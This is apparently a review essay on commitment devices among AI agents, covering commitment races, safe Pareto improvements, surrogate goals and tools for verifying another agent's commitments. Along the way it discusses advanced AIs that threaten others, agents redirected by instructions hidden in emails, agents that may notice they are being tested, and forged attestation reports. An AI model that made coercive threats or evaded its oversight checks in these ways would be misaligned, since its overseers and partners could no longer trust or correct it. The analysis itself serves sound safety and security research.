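When fewer than one third of agents insist, insisting earns more than yielding and spreads. When more than one third insist, yielding earns more, so the population settles at one third. Both agents then insist in one meeting out of nine. These clashes produce nothing, while every other meeting produces 6 points in total, so the average payoff is 8/3 per agent instead of the 3 that everyone would earn if all yielded. At this point, insisters earn no more than yielders.

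Making clashes worse would raise the average in this model. If each agent lost 9 points in a clash, only one agent in twelve would insist, one meeting in 144 would end in a clash, and the average would be about 2.92. This does little to help agents that meet only once over something important, because they have no earlier clashes to learn from and may not recover from the first one.

### Commitment races

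In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that advanced AIs could face strong pressure to commit as early as possible. His argument concerns "consequentialists", agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. He also calls them cowards because they give in to a credible threat whenever resisting would lead to a worse outcome, even if the other side created the danger on purpose.

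Reputation usually restrains both tendencies. A child who gives a bully his lunch money today can expect the bully to return tomorrow, so he has a reason to refuse. But if the stakes are high enough or reputation matters too little, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do.

Kokotajlo uses "first" to mean that the other agent learns of the commitment before making its own choice, not that the commitment came earlier in time. An agent gives in only to commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. If A commits on Monday and B commits on Tuesday without knowing this, B does not give in and they clash.

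Agents have a reason to commit before they have thought enough. An agent that studies the situation for another week may find a better commitment, but it may also discover that the other side has already committed. The agents would do better as a group if they learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. An agent may also prefer not to hear about the other side's commitments. If B knows that A isn't listening, B cannot influence A by committing to a high demand. A can then make its own commitment and wait for B to find out, but this fails if B has stopped listening too.

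Even well-meant commitments can cause conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that bind themselves to punish bullying but define it differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose A and B must divide 100 hours of computing time, every hour is worth the same to both, and A can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 hours each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 33 and B about 67, two thirds of what each could use. If A has bound itself to fight for the first division and B for the second, they fight, even though each wants only what it considers fair.

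Kokotajlo thinks the pressure is especially strong among agents that make decisions by predicting one another's reasoning. Such agents can't bluff, and thinking longer gives the others more time to commit. An agent might respond by becoming "updateless", which means acting on the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. In Kokotajlo's view, that amounts to making many commitments at once.

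Kokotajlo argues that even capable AIs could make disastrous commitments, because the race pushes them to commit early, when they may be less wise than they will be later. To those who point out that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people, he replies that an AI could bind itself permanently by altering its code, could prove its commitments more easily, and might have less to fear from retaliation or a bad reputation. People also make such threats when no authority restrains them.

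Kokotajlo describes his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held, and is not certain that the problem is big. The bargaining game shows that the mechanism is coherent. It is much less clear whether AIs will behave like his bullies and cowards, since others have little reason to threaten an agent known never to give in. But that agent would have to establish its policy before the others committed, so adopting the policy could itself become part of the race to commit first.

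### Conditional and revisable commitments

Supporters of commitment devices can reply that rigid demands are a poor use of them. A could instead promise to match B's choice, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B would then earn 3 by yielding and 0 by insisting, so it would yield.

However, A has to carry out its threat if B is already committed to insisting. A then gets 0, while an agent that was free to yield would get 2. In a population that still contains insisters, agents with this conditional policy therefore earn less than agents that simply yield, even though their threats help to deter insisting.

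A could also make its demand revocable, insisting at first but backing down if B has made an incompatible demand. This prevents the clash but rewards B for insisting, because B gets 4 and A gets 2. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that AIs might foresee this and therefore make unconditional demands.

A platform could impose a waiting period before any commitment takes effect. Two agents that announced incompatible demands on the same day would then learn of the conflict before either was bound, but each would do better if the other withdrew. A rule that cancelled both demands would avoid the conflict and return the agents to where they started. The rule would work only if every agent had to follow it.

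*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026), also from the Center on Long-Term Risk, gives a broader account of how AIs with such powers might bargain. It divides the process into two phases. In the second phase, each agent has settled on a program and knows the other's. Each program specifies its agent's demand and what the agent will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each carries out its fallback, which may be to fight.

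A race could happen in the first phase. At any moment, an agent can commit to some restriction on its program, open or close a channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. It can fix its program in stages. For example, it might hand its decisions to a successor that must bargain impartially, while leaving the size of its demand open until it knows more.

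The final program can be conditional too. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and it fights if they disagree.

DiGiovanni also explains why an agent might close a channel. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it credibly. Bob might rush to commit to a high demand, hoping that she will adapt to it. She can remove that motive by refusing to receive news of his commitments until she is ready. DiGiovanni acknowledges that this is risky because Bob might do the same.

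The model assumes that two agents bargain alone, that their commitments are fully credible, and that they have no private information. It leaves out reputation and the choices of the AIs' developers. Clashes remain possible because the agents' beliefs about each other may be wrong and they need not reach a Nash equilibrium. The model is qualitative, so it identifies alternatives to racing but doesn't predict how often agents would take them.

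### Safe Pareto improvements

Agents that can't agree on who should yield may still agree to make clashes less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is an agreement that leaves every player at least as well off however the original game would have been resolved. In the cluster example, if A and B are each confident of getting 4, neither will accept an agreement that gives them 3 each. But both could accept one that improved the outcome of a clash and left every other outcome unchanged. They wouldn't have to estimate how likely a clash was, or reveal their estimates to each other.

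*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea with a dispute between two countries over an oil-rich desert. Each parliament lets an expert commission decide whether to demand the desert and whether to send an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each country does better by arming, whatever the other does. So both arm by default, and if both commissions demand the desert, there is a war.

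The parliaments don't know what their commissions will demand, but they can still agree to give them new instructions to send no army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war.

| Demands | Payoffs by default | Payoffs the commissions are told to assume | Real payoffs under the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only country 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
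| Only country 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Both countries | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. If those demands would have led to war, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, nothing changes. For example, in the equilibrium that treats both countries alike, each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time. The agreement then raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1, but the parliaments can accept it without knowing that figure.

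This result assumes that the delegates never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. It also requires that the parliaments can make their instructions public, binding and conditional on each other. If only one country disarmed, the other could send its army and get 5, leaving the first with −5.

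A surrogate goal applies similar reasoning to threats. An AI's owner gives it a strong aversion to something harmless, such as the deletion of a worthless file, so that a blackmailer threatens the file instead of the owner's property. The AI should give in exactly as often as it would have before, but the owner loses nothing of value if the blackmailer carries out the threat. The blackmailer has to believe that the AI cares about the file.

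### Renegotiating after a clash

Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments cannot estimate how likely war is. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) considers players who do hold beliefs about one another, possibly wrong ones, and who can still clash. In the cluster example, A may think that B's program probably insists unless it faces a program that always insists, in which case it backs down. A then submits a program that always insists. If B reasons the same way, both programs insist and both players get 0.

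DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a second step to each program.

1. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions.
2. If the result is wasteful, each program lists the better outcomes that it would accept instead.
3. If the lists overlap, the programs carry out an outcome from the overlap. Otherwise they follow their original instructions.

When A and B both insist, A's program can offer any outcome that gives B exactly 2 and A between 2 and 4. B's program makes the mirror-image offer. The only outcome in both offers is 2 each, so the programs choose it instead of 0 each. A's offer doesn't reward B for insisting, because B could have had 2 by yielding at once.

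DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players will be at least as happy with programs that guarantee each player the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome, which is 2 in this game, as with programs that don't. The proof assumes that the players choose their programs independently, read each other's code exactly, and are certain that their willingness to renegotiate won't make anyone bargain harder against them, but it doesn't require them to agree on what is fair. The guarantee can't be any higher without further assumptions.

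The assumption about harder bargaining is crucial. If one third of the population still insisted, renegotiating clashes to 2 each would raise the average payoff from 2.67 to 2.89. But insisting would now earn 4 against an agent that yields and 2 against one that insists, while yielding would earn 3 and 2. Insisting would never be worse, so agents would copy it until everyone insisted and earned 2, less than the 2.67 they averaged when clashes left them with nothing. Renegotiating to 3 each would avoid this loss, but the agents would then have to agree on the equal split they had failed to reach in the first place.

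Oesterheld and Conitzer's commissions don't have this incentive, because they still treat a clash as a war. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two versions of the condition that renegotiating agents would need to meet instead. The first requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its partner takes part in the agreement. The second also requires that the agent would have made that demand if it had known in advance that its partner would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that its partner would not take part. The insisters that spread through the population fail the second condition in this way.

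Researchers have not settled which condition is necessary. The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to find out whether the 2025 theorem holds when one agent commits before the other. It has also found that the published program offers its fallback too freely, which leaves it open to exploitation. Making the offer conditional looks like an easy fix, but the organisation says it still needs to check this formally.

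### Promises that others can check afterwards

Changing a delegate's goals or reading its program requires close access to how it makes decisions. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) rely only on promises that an observer can check by watching the players' actions. Courts or concern for reputation could then enforce these promises.

The main device is a token game, in which the players promise to carry out a particular plan for each possible result and then write down their choices on paper. In one example, two countries dispute part of a newly navigable seaway. By default, each gets 2 if both make their claims through diplomacy and −10 if both send their navies. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

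The countries could do better by sometimes letting one of them control the whole seaway, which is worth 8 to that country and −1 to the other. This would not happen by default, because a country that claims the other's waters provokes international outrage, but they can use a lottery to decide who gets the seaway. If only one country writes "navy", it gets the whole seaway with probability two thirds, and the other country gets it with probability one third. On average, the country that wrote "navy" still gets 5, and the other gets 2 instead of 0.

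They plan similar lotteries for the other results, so that every default payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2. A payoff of 2 becomes 3.2, and −10 becomes −4. (The paper's table has −5.5 instead of −4, which doesn't fit its formula.) No payoff falls, and the relative differences between the payoffs stay the same. Under Oesterheld and Conitzer's two assumptions, the countries should therefore write down what they would otherwise have done.

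This agreement requires a lottery that both sides trust and a way to enforce its results. Enforcement could be hard. A payoff of −4 after both write "navy" means an even chance of shared control or war, so the countries would have to fight if the lottery result was war.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that if all the players can credibly reveal what they would have done and promise to act on it, an improvement exists in every game that could end wastefully. This result is stronger, but it requires players to prove something about a choice they never made.

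### How widely these agreements apply

Token games cannot help A and B with their cluster. Three of the game's four outcomes already produce the maximum total of 6 points, so no agreement can make one agent better off in those outcomes without hurting the other. The payoffs of 2, 3 and 4 must therefore stay as they are. If a token game must also preserve the relative differences between payoffs, the payoff of 0 for a clash can't rise either.

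Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) find a way around this in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* by involving an outsider. A and B play a token game and promise that, whatever its result, both will yield in the real game, which produces 6 points in total. They then make payments so that each ends up with the payoff the original table gives for the token result. If they clash in the token game, each is due 0, so all 6 points are left over. A and B sell the outsider the right to these leftover points in advance.

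If one third of agents insist, a clash happens one time in nine, so this right is worth 6 × 1/9 = 2/3 of a point. Each agent receives half the price, or 1/3, whatever happens. This adds the same amount to every payoff, so their incentives don't change. Their average payoff rises from 8/3 to 3, which makes up for everything they had lost in clashes.

Only the buyer, who is making an ordinary bet, has to estimate the chance of a clash. The buyer also profits from clashes, so it must have no influence on play. A and B must make no other commitments before the sale, and they must not see the price until they have played, because the price could change what they expect of each other. If these conditions hold and someone will pay for the right, an improvement exists in almost every game where a wasteful result is possible.

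To see how often the other methods work, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine actions per player.

| Method | Games with a safe Pareto improvement | Games in which both players can gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving delegates new goals | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Token games | 9.0% | 8.1% |
| Token games, with promises to destroy some payoff | 10.6% | 8.0% |
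| Token games, with payments between players | 46.3% | 13.3% |

Payments make a large difference to the first figure, but in most of the additional games only one player can gain. The other loses nothing by agreeing but has no reason to agree. Payments also make it harder to choose among possible improvements, because players can use them to shift gains between themselves. Random payoffs are convenient for testing, but they are not a sample of the disputes AI agents will face, so these percentages are a better guide to the methods' relative power than to how often they would work in practice.

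Timing could matter more than either, because an AI that has already locked itself into a rigid demand may be unable to adopt any of these agreements. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it worries that early AIs or their developers could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI from changing its goals without human approval. This is a sensible precaution, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a conflict cut it off from everyone who could approve the change.

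## Can another agent verify a commitment?

Commitment devices help only if the other agent can tell a working commitment from a fake or broken one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that the agent will follow through, but an agent can also believe a forgery. Suppose A shows B a program that will match B's action in the Prisoner's Dilemma. B can safely rely on it only if four claims are true:

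1. The file that B reads is the program A has chosen.
2. That program is the one that runs.
3. Nobody can replace or stop it before it acts.
4. It will behave as it appears to.

Agent A could show agent B an outdated program file, or show the right file and run another. A's owner could start the right program and replace it later. Even if the program stays in place, it may contain a flaw or a hidden instruction that B has missed. Evidence that A is running the file B saw therefore doesn't establish that A will keep running it, or that the program will do what A committed to.

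With the standard payoffs, B cooperates if it thinks the matching promise has a better than one-in-three chance of working. If B is 90% sure of each of the four claims, given that the ones before it hold, it is about 66% sure of all four and cooperates. At 75% for each, it is about 32% sure of all four and defects.

Five kinds of tool can supply some of the evidence:

| Tool | Is the file genuine? | Is the program running? | Is it safe from replacement and shutdown? | Will it behave as it appears to? |
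| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment scheme, a digital sealed envelope | Yes, once opened | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make | Shows who approved it | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Agent identifier, a registered name | Only through attached certificates | No evidence | No evidence | Only through past conduct |
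| Remote attestation, a report from secure hardware | Yes, if B knows the approved version | Yes, at the time of the report | Reveals a replacement but can't prevent a shutdown | No evidence |
| Smart contract with a deposit, a public program that holds money | For the contract only | For the contract only | For the contract only | Gives the agent a reason to |

### Sealing and signing a program

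In a program game, both players submit their programs at the same time. Over a network, one program arrives first, so the slower player could read it and adapt. A cryptographic commitment scheme prevents this. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) illustrates the idea with a game in which player 1 seals one of two options in an envelope and player 2 then picks an option. Player 1 wins if it opens the envelope and the options differ, and loses if it destroys the envelope.

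The digital version works as follows:

1. The sender combines its choice, a 0 or a 1, with a random string and computes a commitment string and a key.
2. It sends the commitment string and keeps the key.
3. After the receiver has made its own choice, the sender reveals the key.
4. The receiver runs a check on the string and the key, which returns either the original choice or an error.

The scheme has to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that a receiver with realistic computing power cannot tell a sealed 0 from a sealed 1. Binding means that no key opens the sealed string to a different choice. To seal a whole program, an agent can combine it with a secret random string and publish a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. The random string prevents B from hashing likely programs until it finds a match.

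Two agents can exchange sealed programs and unseal them afterwards, so that neither can tailor its program to the other's. This doesn't help agents that make incompatible demands, since each seals its demand without seeing the other's. An agent can also refuse to unseal its program after reading the other's, so both need a rule for that case, such as treating refusal as defection. Unsealing shows only which program an agent chose, which may not be the one it runs.

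Digital signatures help B identify who vouches for a program. The signer signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) explains that an attacker without the private key cannot forge a valid signature. But a signature only shows that someone with the key signed, and software can copy a key. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model.

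An agent identifier is a name to which other agents can attach signatures, certificates and a record of past conduct. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests identifying each running instance, because two instances of one model can have different users and behave differently. It also proposes linking agents to a person or company that others can hold to account. Without this link, an owner could replace an agent that had a bad record with an identical one under a new name.

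A certificate is only as reliable as its issuer. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often did not check them. Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without one. Signals have this problem when opportunists can obtain them at least as easily as reliable agents can.

### Checking what runs

Remote attestation is meant to show that A is running the program it has displayed. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area that a processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The accounts in Jin, Duan and colleagues' *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) suggest the following procedure:

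1. The hardware loads the program and records its hash, known as a measurement.
2. B sends a random number, so that A cannot reuse an old report.
3. The hardware issues a report containing the measurement, B's number and, if needed, a hash of the program's input and output. It signs the report with a key that A does not have.
4. B checks the signature using a public key from the manufacturer or cloud provider. It also compares the measurement with the one it expects from the published program.

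Jin and colleagues tested this with the open-source agent OpenClaw and open-source filters that screen its messages. They ran the filters in secure hardware on Amazon's cloud, then tampered with a line of the filter's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the agent's response in another 100. B's side of the procedure detected every change. The secure hardware made filtering and responding 25% to 38% slower, and the machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18 times as much as an ordinary one.

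This is good evidence that attestation can show which filter ran, but it does not show that the agent was safe. One filter recognised only 54% of unsafe messages, and a developer who knows a filter's code can look for ways around it. The measurement also left out the agent, whose language model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside servers. Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

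B learns little from the measurement if the program is secret. As *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains, A can then prove that a program ran correctly, but B doesn't know which program it was. A zero-knowledge proof establishes a fact about secret data without revealing the data. It could show that some secret program never defects on a cooperator, but not that A is running that program.

The survey's solution is to combine attestation with an audit. An auditor inspects the secret program and publishes its verdict with the program's hash, and B checks that the hash matches the one in A's report. The auditor could be a language model inside the secure hardware, so the code would never have to leave it. B would still have to trust the auditor's judgement, which is the weakness TRUSTe exposed.

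B must also trust whoever hosts the machine, because someone with physical access to it can forge attestation reports, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* (2026). The chip maker AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix, because its product is not meant to resist physical attacks. Two rival firms would therefore do better to run their agents in a data centre that neither controls.

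### Updates and shutdowns

A report describes a program at one moment, and the program can change afterwards. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists such changes among the problems for agents that rely on each other's code. Jin and colleagues' system issues a new report for every request. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a proposal for agents from different organisations, checks an agent only when a request first enters the network and does not check the agents the request reaches later.

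Frequent reports help B notice a replacement but do not prevent one. If A's promise concerns next week, A's program has to refuse updates until then, and its owner can still shut it down. Chan and colleagues make this point about commitments built into an agent's weights, the numbers it learns in training. If B has already sent its price data, A's owner can keep the advantage by shutting A down before it replies. The two agents could avoid this by giving their files to a secure program that releases both at once, or A could put up money that it loses if it fails to deliver.

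### Why language-model agents are harder to verify

The text of a short program such as DUPOC determines its behaviour, whereas a language-model agent's behaviour depends on its weights, its prompt, the tools it can use, whatever it reads while working, and random sampling. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, therefore distinguish between the identities of a model, an agent built on it, and a running process. Two agents with identical weights can act differently because their prompts differ. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a credential verifying an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behaviour.

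*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* covers several of these parts. Before an agent runs, the system compares its model, tools and a hash of its prompt with approved versions, and refuses to run the agent if anything differs. But an attacker can redirect an agent with instructions hidden in an email, without changing anything the system checks. And whenever the operator improves the prompt, its hash changes, so B has to decide again whether to trust the agent.

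B could test an exact copy of A, but random sampling can miss rare defections. An agent with a 3% chance of defecting in each trial would still cooperate in all of 100 trials about 5% of the time. If the copy cooperates in all 100, B can be fairly confident that A seldom defects under the test conditions, but a rare trigger could still make A defect. The test is even less informative if the agent can tell that it is being tested, as with programs that simulate each other.

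B could instead monitor what A does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system that attests whether the observed actions of agents on large computing clusters stay within limits derived from their assigned jobs. With this approach, B doesn't have to predict A's behaviour from its code, but a record of permitted actions doesn't guarantee that A's next action will be permitted.

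### Deposits and enforced limits

A deposit gives A a reason to cooperate even if B can't verify A's code. Suppose A locks money in a smart contract on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. The contract returns the deposit if A cooperates and keeps it if A is caught defecting. If the contract detects every breach, any deposit above 2 is enough, because A earns 5 before losing the deposit if it defects on a cooperator and 3 if it cooperates. If the contract detects a breach only with probability *p*, the deposit must exceed 2/*p*.

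B now has to verify the contract instead of the agent, which is usually easier because the contract is short and public and the network runs it as written. B still has to check that nobody kept the power to change the contract and that A can't withdraw the money before the contract has detected a breach. B must also check that the deposit covers only this deal. If A used one deposit of 3 to reassure ten partners and then defected on all of them, it would gain 20 and lose 3. An agent that can run many copies of itself could do this to all ten at once.

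A smart contract cannot observe most of the world directly. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about a building's condition, which requires a reliable digital source of information about the building. A contract between A and B would likewise need a reliable source of information about whether prices were stale.

Another approach is to block forbidden actions before they happen. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes running an agent inside an "Airlock", an open program that controls all its contact with the outside world. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action respects the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails.

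In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and allows the agent to send the passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel's rating is 5, so the agent can't produce a valid proof. It also can't produce one when a malicious email tells it to send the passport elsewhere. Once the agent proves that the bookings are complete and the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

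Both sides use remote attestation to check the Airlock, and neither has to inspect the agent. This is an advantage because the Airlock stays the same whichever model the agent uses. Both sides still have to trust the Airlock's software, its proof checker and its descriptions of what each tool does. The hotel ratings come from an AI model that both sides chose, and those ratings count even if they are wrong. For failures that the Airlock can't prevent, Ciliberto and colleagues mention deposits and insurance, which also require evidence that a failure occurred.

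### Lessons from blockchain markets

Automated traders on blockchains already use commitment devices against hostile opponents, with large sums at stake. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that research on cooperative AI often overlooks problems these markets have exposed.

One problem is privacy. A trader's order is a commitment to buy or sell, but the operator that arranges orders in the shared record sees it before it takes effect. Suppose trader A offers up to $105 for an asset that costs $100. The operator can buy the asset first and sell it to A for $105. An agent that shows its strategy to a mediator takes a similar risk. But if it hides the strategy, other agents have less evidence that its commitment is genuine.

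Commitments also need integrity, meaning they must still work as promised once in force. Cryptographic proofs can establish that a program ran correctly, but in 2023 their overhead was 10 to 20 times for a model the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Most systems instead monitored conduct and penalised breaches. Sun and colleagues warn that penalties are inadequate when a breach can occasionally pay far more than usual, citing an incident that caused a $20 million loss. A deposit that covers only the usual gain will not deter an agent that is waiting for a much larger one.

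Even a contract that runs perfectly can produce the wrong result if someone manipulates its inputs. Agents might misreport what they have observed, bribe the mediator or block other agents' messages. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two drivers who follow a random traffic signal. Each earns about 4.33 on average if both obey. A driver can sometimes gain 1 by disobeying, so a deposit of more than 1 would deter both from doing so. But a driver could also bribe the signal's operator to favour it every time, which would raise its payoff to 7 while it still obeyed the signal. Since the signal is supposed to be random, no single result would prove the fraud.

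### Other ways to make a commitment credible

Leskelä groups the ways advanced AI systems might make commitments into six approaches: transparent designs, central arbitrators, networks of trust, automatic devices, delegation and repeated dealings. An ideal approach would support many kinds of commitment, work for many kinds of AI system and use fewer resources than the resulting cooperation was worth. Leskelä finds no approach that clearly meets all three standards.

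Program equilibrium requires agents to read each other's code, which transparent designs would allow. An AI might rebuild itself to be easier to read, but other agents would struggle to rule out that it had secretly changed something in its surroundings before doing so. A central arbitrator with far more computing power could assess agents that cannot assess each other, although it might use more resources than the extra cooperation is worth. A network of trust could use fewer. For example, if A and B trust each other because they share components, and B and C trust each other because of past dealings, B can vouch for A to C and for C to A.

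An owner could also delegate to an agent with different goals, but others may find the delegate as hard to understand as its owner. Repeated dealings give agents a reason to keep their word, but not if they are waiting to break it when the stakes are larger. Automatic devices, such as deposits, are easier to verify because they are simple, but they can misfire. Leskelä notes that unforeseen details such as unusual weather have nearly caused mistaken launches of nuclear weapons.

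Leskelä also suggests that verification may favour cooperation over threats. B benefits from checking A's promise to cooperate, so it has a reason to make the effort. It has no such reason to help A prove that a threat is real, and may prefer not to look. This is somewhat reassuring for those who worry about commitment races. However, a simple automatic device can make a threat obvious without B's help.

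### What is in use and what is proposed

Tools that identify agents are the most developed. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guidelines and rated only one entry, which covers SPIFFE, as ready for production. SPIFFE gives each running process a short-lived credential after checking the process's properties. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared keys. If several agents share a key, a partner can't tell from the key which of them it is dealing with.

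According to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare recognises registered agents, and a system called Web Bot Auth lets sites check their signatures. An ordinary script can use the same identity, so a valid signature doesn't even show that a language model is involved. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests at the end of 2025.

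Secure hardware and smart contracts are in commercial use, but attestation designed for AI agents is at an earlier stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published a general architecture for attestation in 2023 and a format for attestation tokens in 2025. Formats for reporting attestation results were still drafts in May 2026, according to *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026). Jin and colleagues built a working prototype, while *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* exists only as a simulation that compares hashes within a single process and produces no signed reports. Ciliberto and colleagues have published code and computer-checked proofs for their Airlock, but have so far developed it only for one agent under one contract.

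## Commitments that are observed with error

Attestation, signatures and deposits can give an agent good evidence of another's commitment, but seldom certainty. Bagwell (1992) found in *Commitment and Observability in Games* that even a slight chance of error eliminates the advantage of committing first, so an agent whose commitment B misreads once in a hundred times would lose the whole advantage, not just a little of it.

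### Why a confident follower ignores what it sees

In Bagwell's example, one firm in a market moves before the other. The leader, A, can sell a large quantity (S) or a moderate one (C). The follower, B, can sell a small quantity (S) or a moderate one (C). The letters stand for Stackelberg and Cournot, two economists who modelled such markets.

| | B plays S | B plays C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
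| A plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the two choose at the same time, C dominates S for A, because it earns 6 instead of 5 when B plays S, and 4 instead of 3 when B plays C. B does best by matching A's choice, so both play C and each earns 4. If A moves first and B sees its choice, A plays S, B matches it, and A earns 5. B then earns 2, so it would be better off if it could not see A's choice.

Now suppose that B misreads A's choice with a small probability *e*. If B is certain that A plays S, it will treat any observation of C as an error and play S anyway. A can then earn 6 by switching to C, because B's response won't change. A's commitment to S therefore can't be part of a pure-strategy equilibrium, where nobody randomises. The only such equilibrium is for both to play C, which returns A's payoff to 4. This holds whether *e* is 10% or one in a billion.

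B does not ignore the signal because it is unreliable. It ignores the signal because it believes it already knows the answer.

### How randomising restores the commitment

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's claim depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. When the error is small, Bagwell's game always has such an equilibrium with an outcome close to that of full commitment. In this equilibrium, A usually plays S but plays C just often enough that B still has reason to respond to what it observes.

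1. Suppose A plays S with probability 1 − *e* and C with probability *e*. B gains 1 by matching A's letter in either case, so it prefers S whenever it thinks S is more likely than C.
2. If B sees S, then S is much more likely, and B plays S.
3. If B sees C, there are two explanations. Either A played S and B misread it, which has probability (1 − *e*)*e*, or A played C and B read it correctly, which has probability *e*(1 − *e*). These are equal, so B is willing to play either letter. Let *y* be the probability that it plays S.
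4. A must also be willing to play either letter. It earns 1 more by playing C than S, and 2 more when B plays S than when B plays C. The two effects cancel if playing S makes B exactly 50 percentage points more likely to play S. That requires (1 − 2*e*)(1 − *y*) = 1/2, so *y* = (1 − 4*e*)/(2 − 4*e*).

A's average payoff is then 5 − *e*/(1 − 2*e*), which approaches 5 as the error vanishes.

| Chance of misreading | A plays S | B plays S after seeing C | A's payoff |
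| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 90% | 38% | 4.88 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.67 |

The equilibrium disappears once *e* exceeds 1/4, because *y* would have to be negative. Beyond that point, A would do better playing C even if B believed everything it saw. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, confirmed the limit by solving the game on a computer for 99 levels of accuracy. The high-commitment equilibrium also exists when the signal is right at most a quarter of the time, because B can learn as much from a signal that is usually wrong as from one that is usually right.

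The reply partly extends to larger groups. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that in almost all games with several leaders and followers, small observation errors leave at least one of the error-free outcomes approximately unchanged.

### Which equilibrium agents would reach

When the observation error is small, Bagwell's game has three equilibria, the two already described and one in which A plays S with probability only *e* and earns slightly more than 4. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of equilibrium selection selects the high-commitment equilibrium, but other evidence is divided.

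Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested a game of the same form on 142 people, who played for money and met a new partner in every round. After five rounds with a 1% error, 19 of 20 leaders committed to S. With a 10% error, the number rose from 7 of 20 in the first round to 14 in the fifth. In a longer session with the same error, it rose from 3 of 11 to 9 over ten rounds. Followers mostly treated the signal as accurate, playing C in only 16 of the 212 cases where they saw S, and the leaders learned to expect this.

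Oddly, the leaders committed less reliably when followers could see their moves without error, with 14 of 20 playing S in the last round. Huck and Müller suspect that these players were bored. The experiment is good evidence that people don't reason like Bagwell's follower, but it is less clear that AI agents would depart from that reasoning in the same helpful way.

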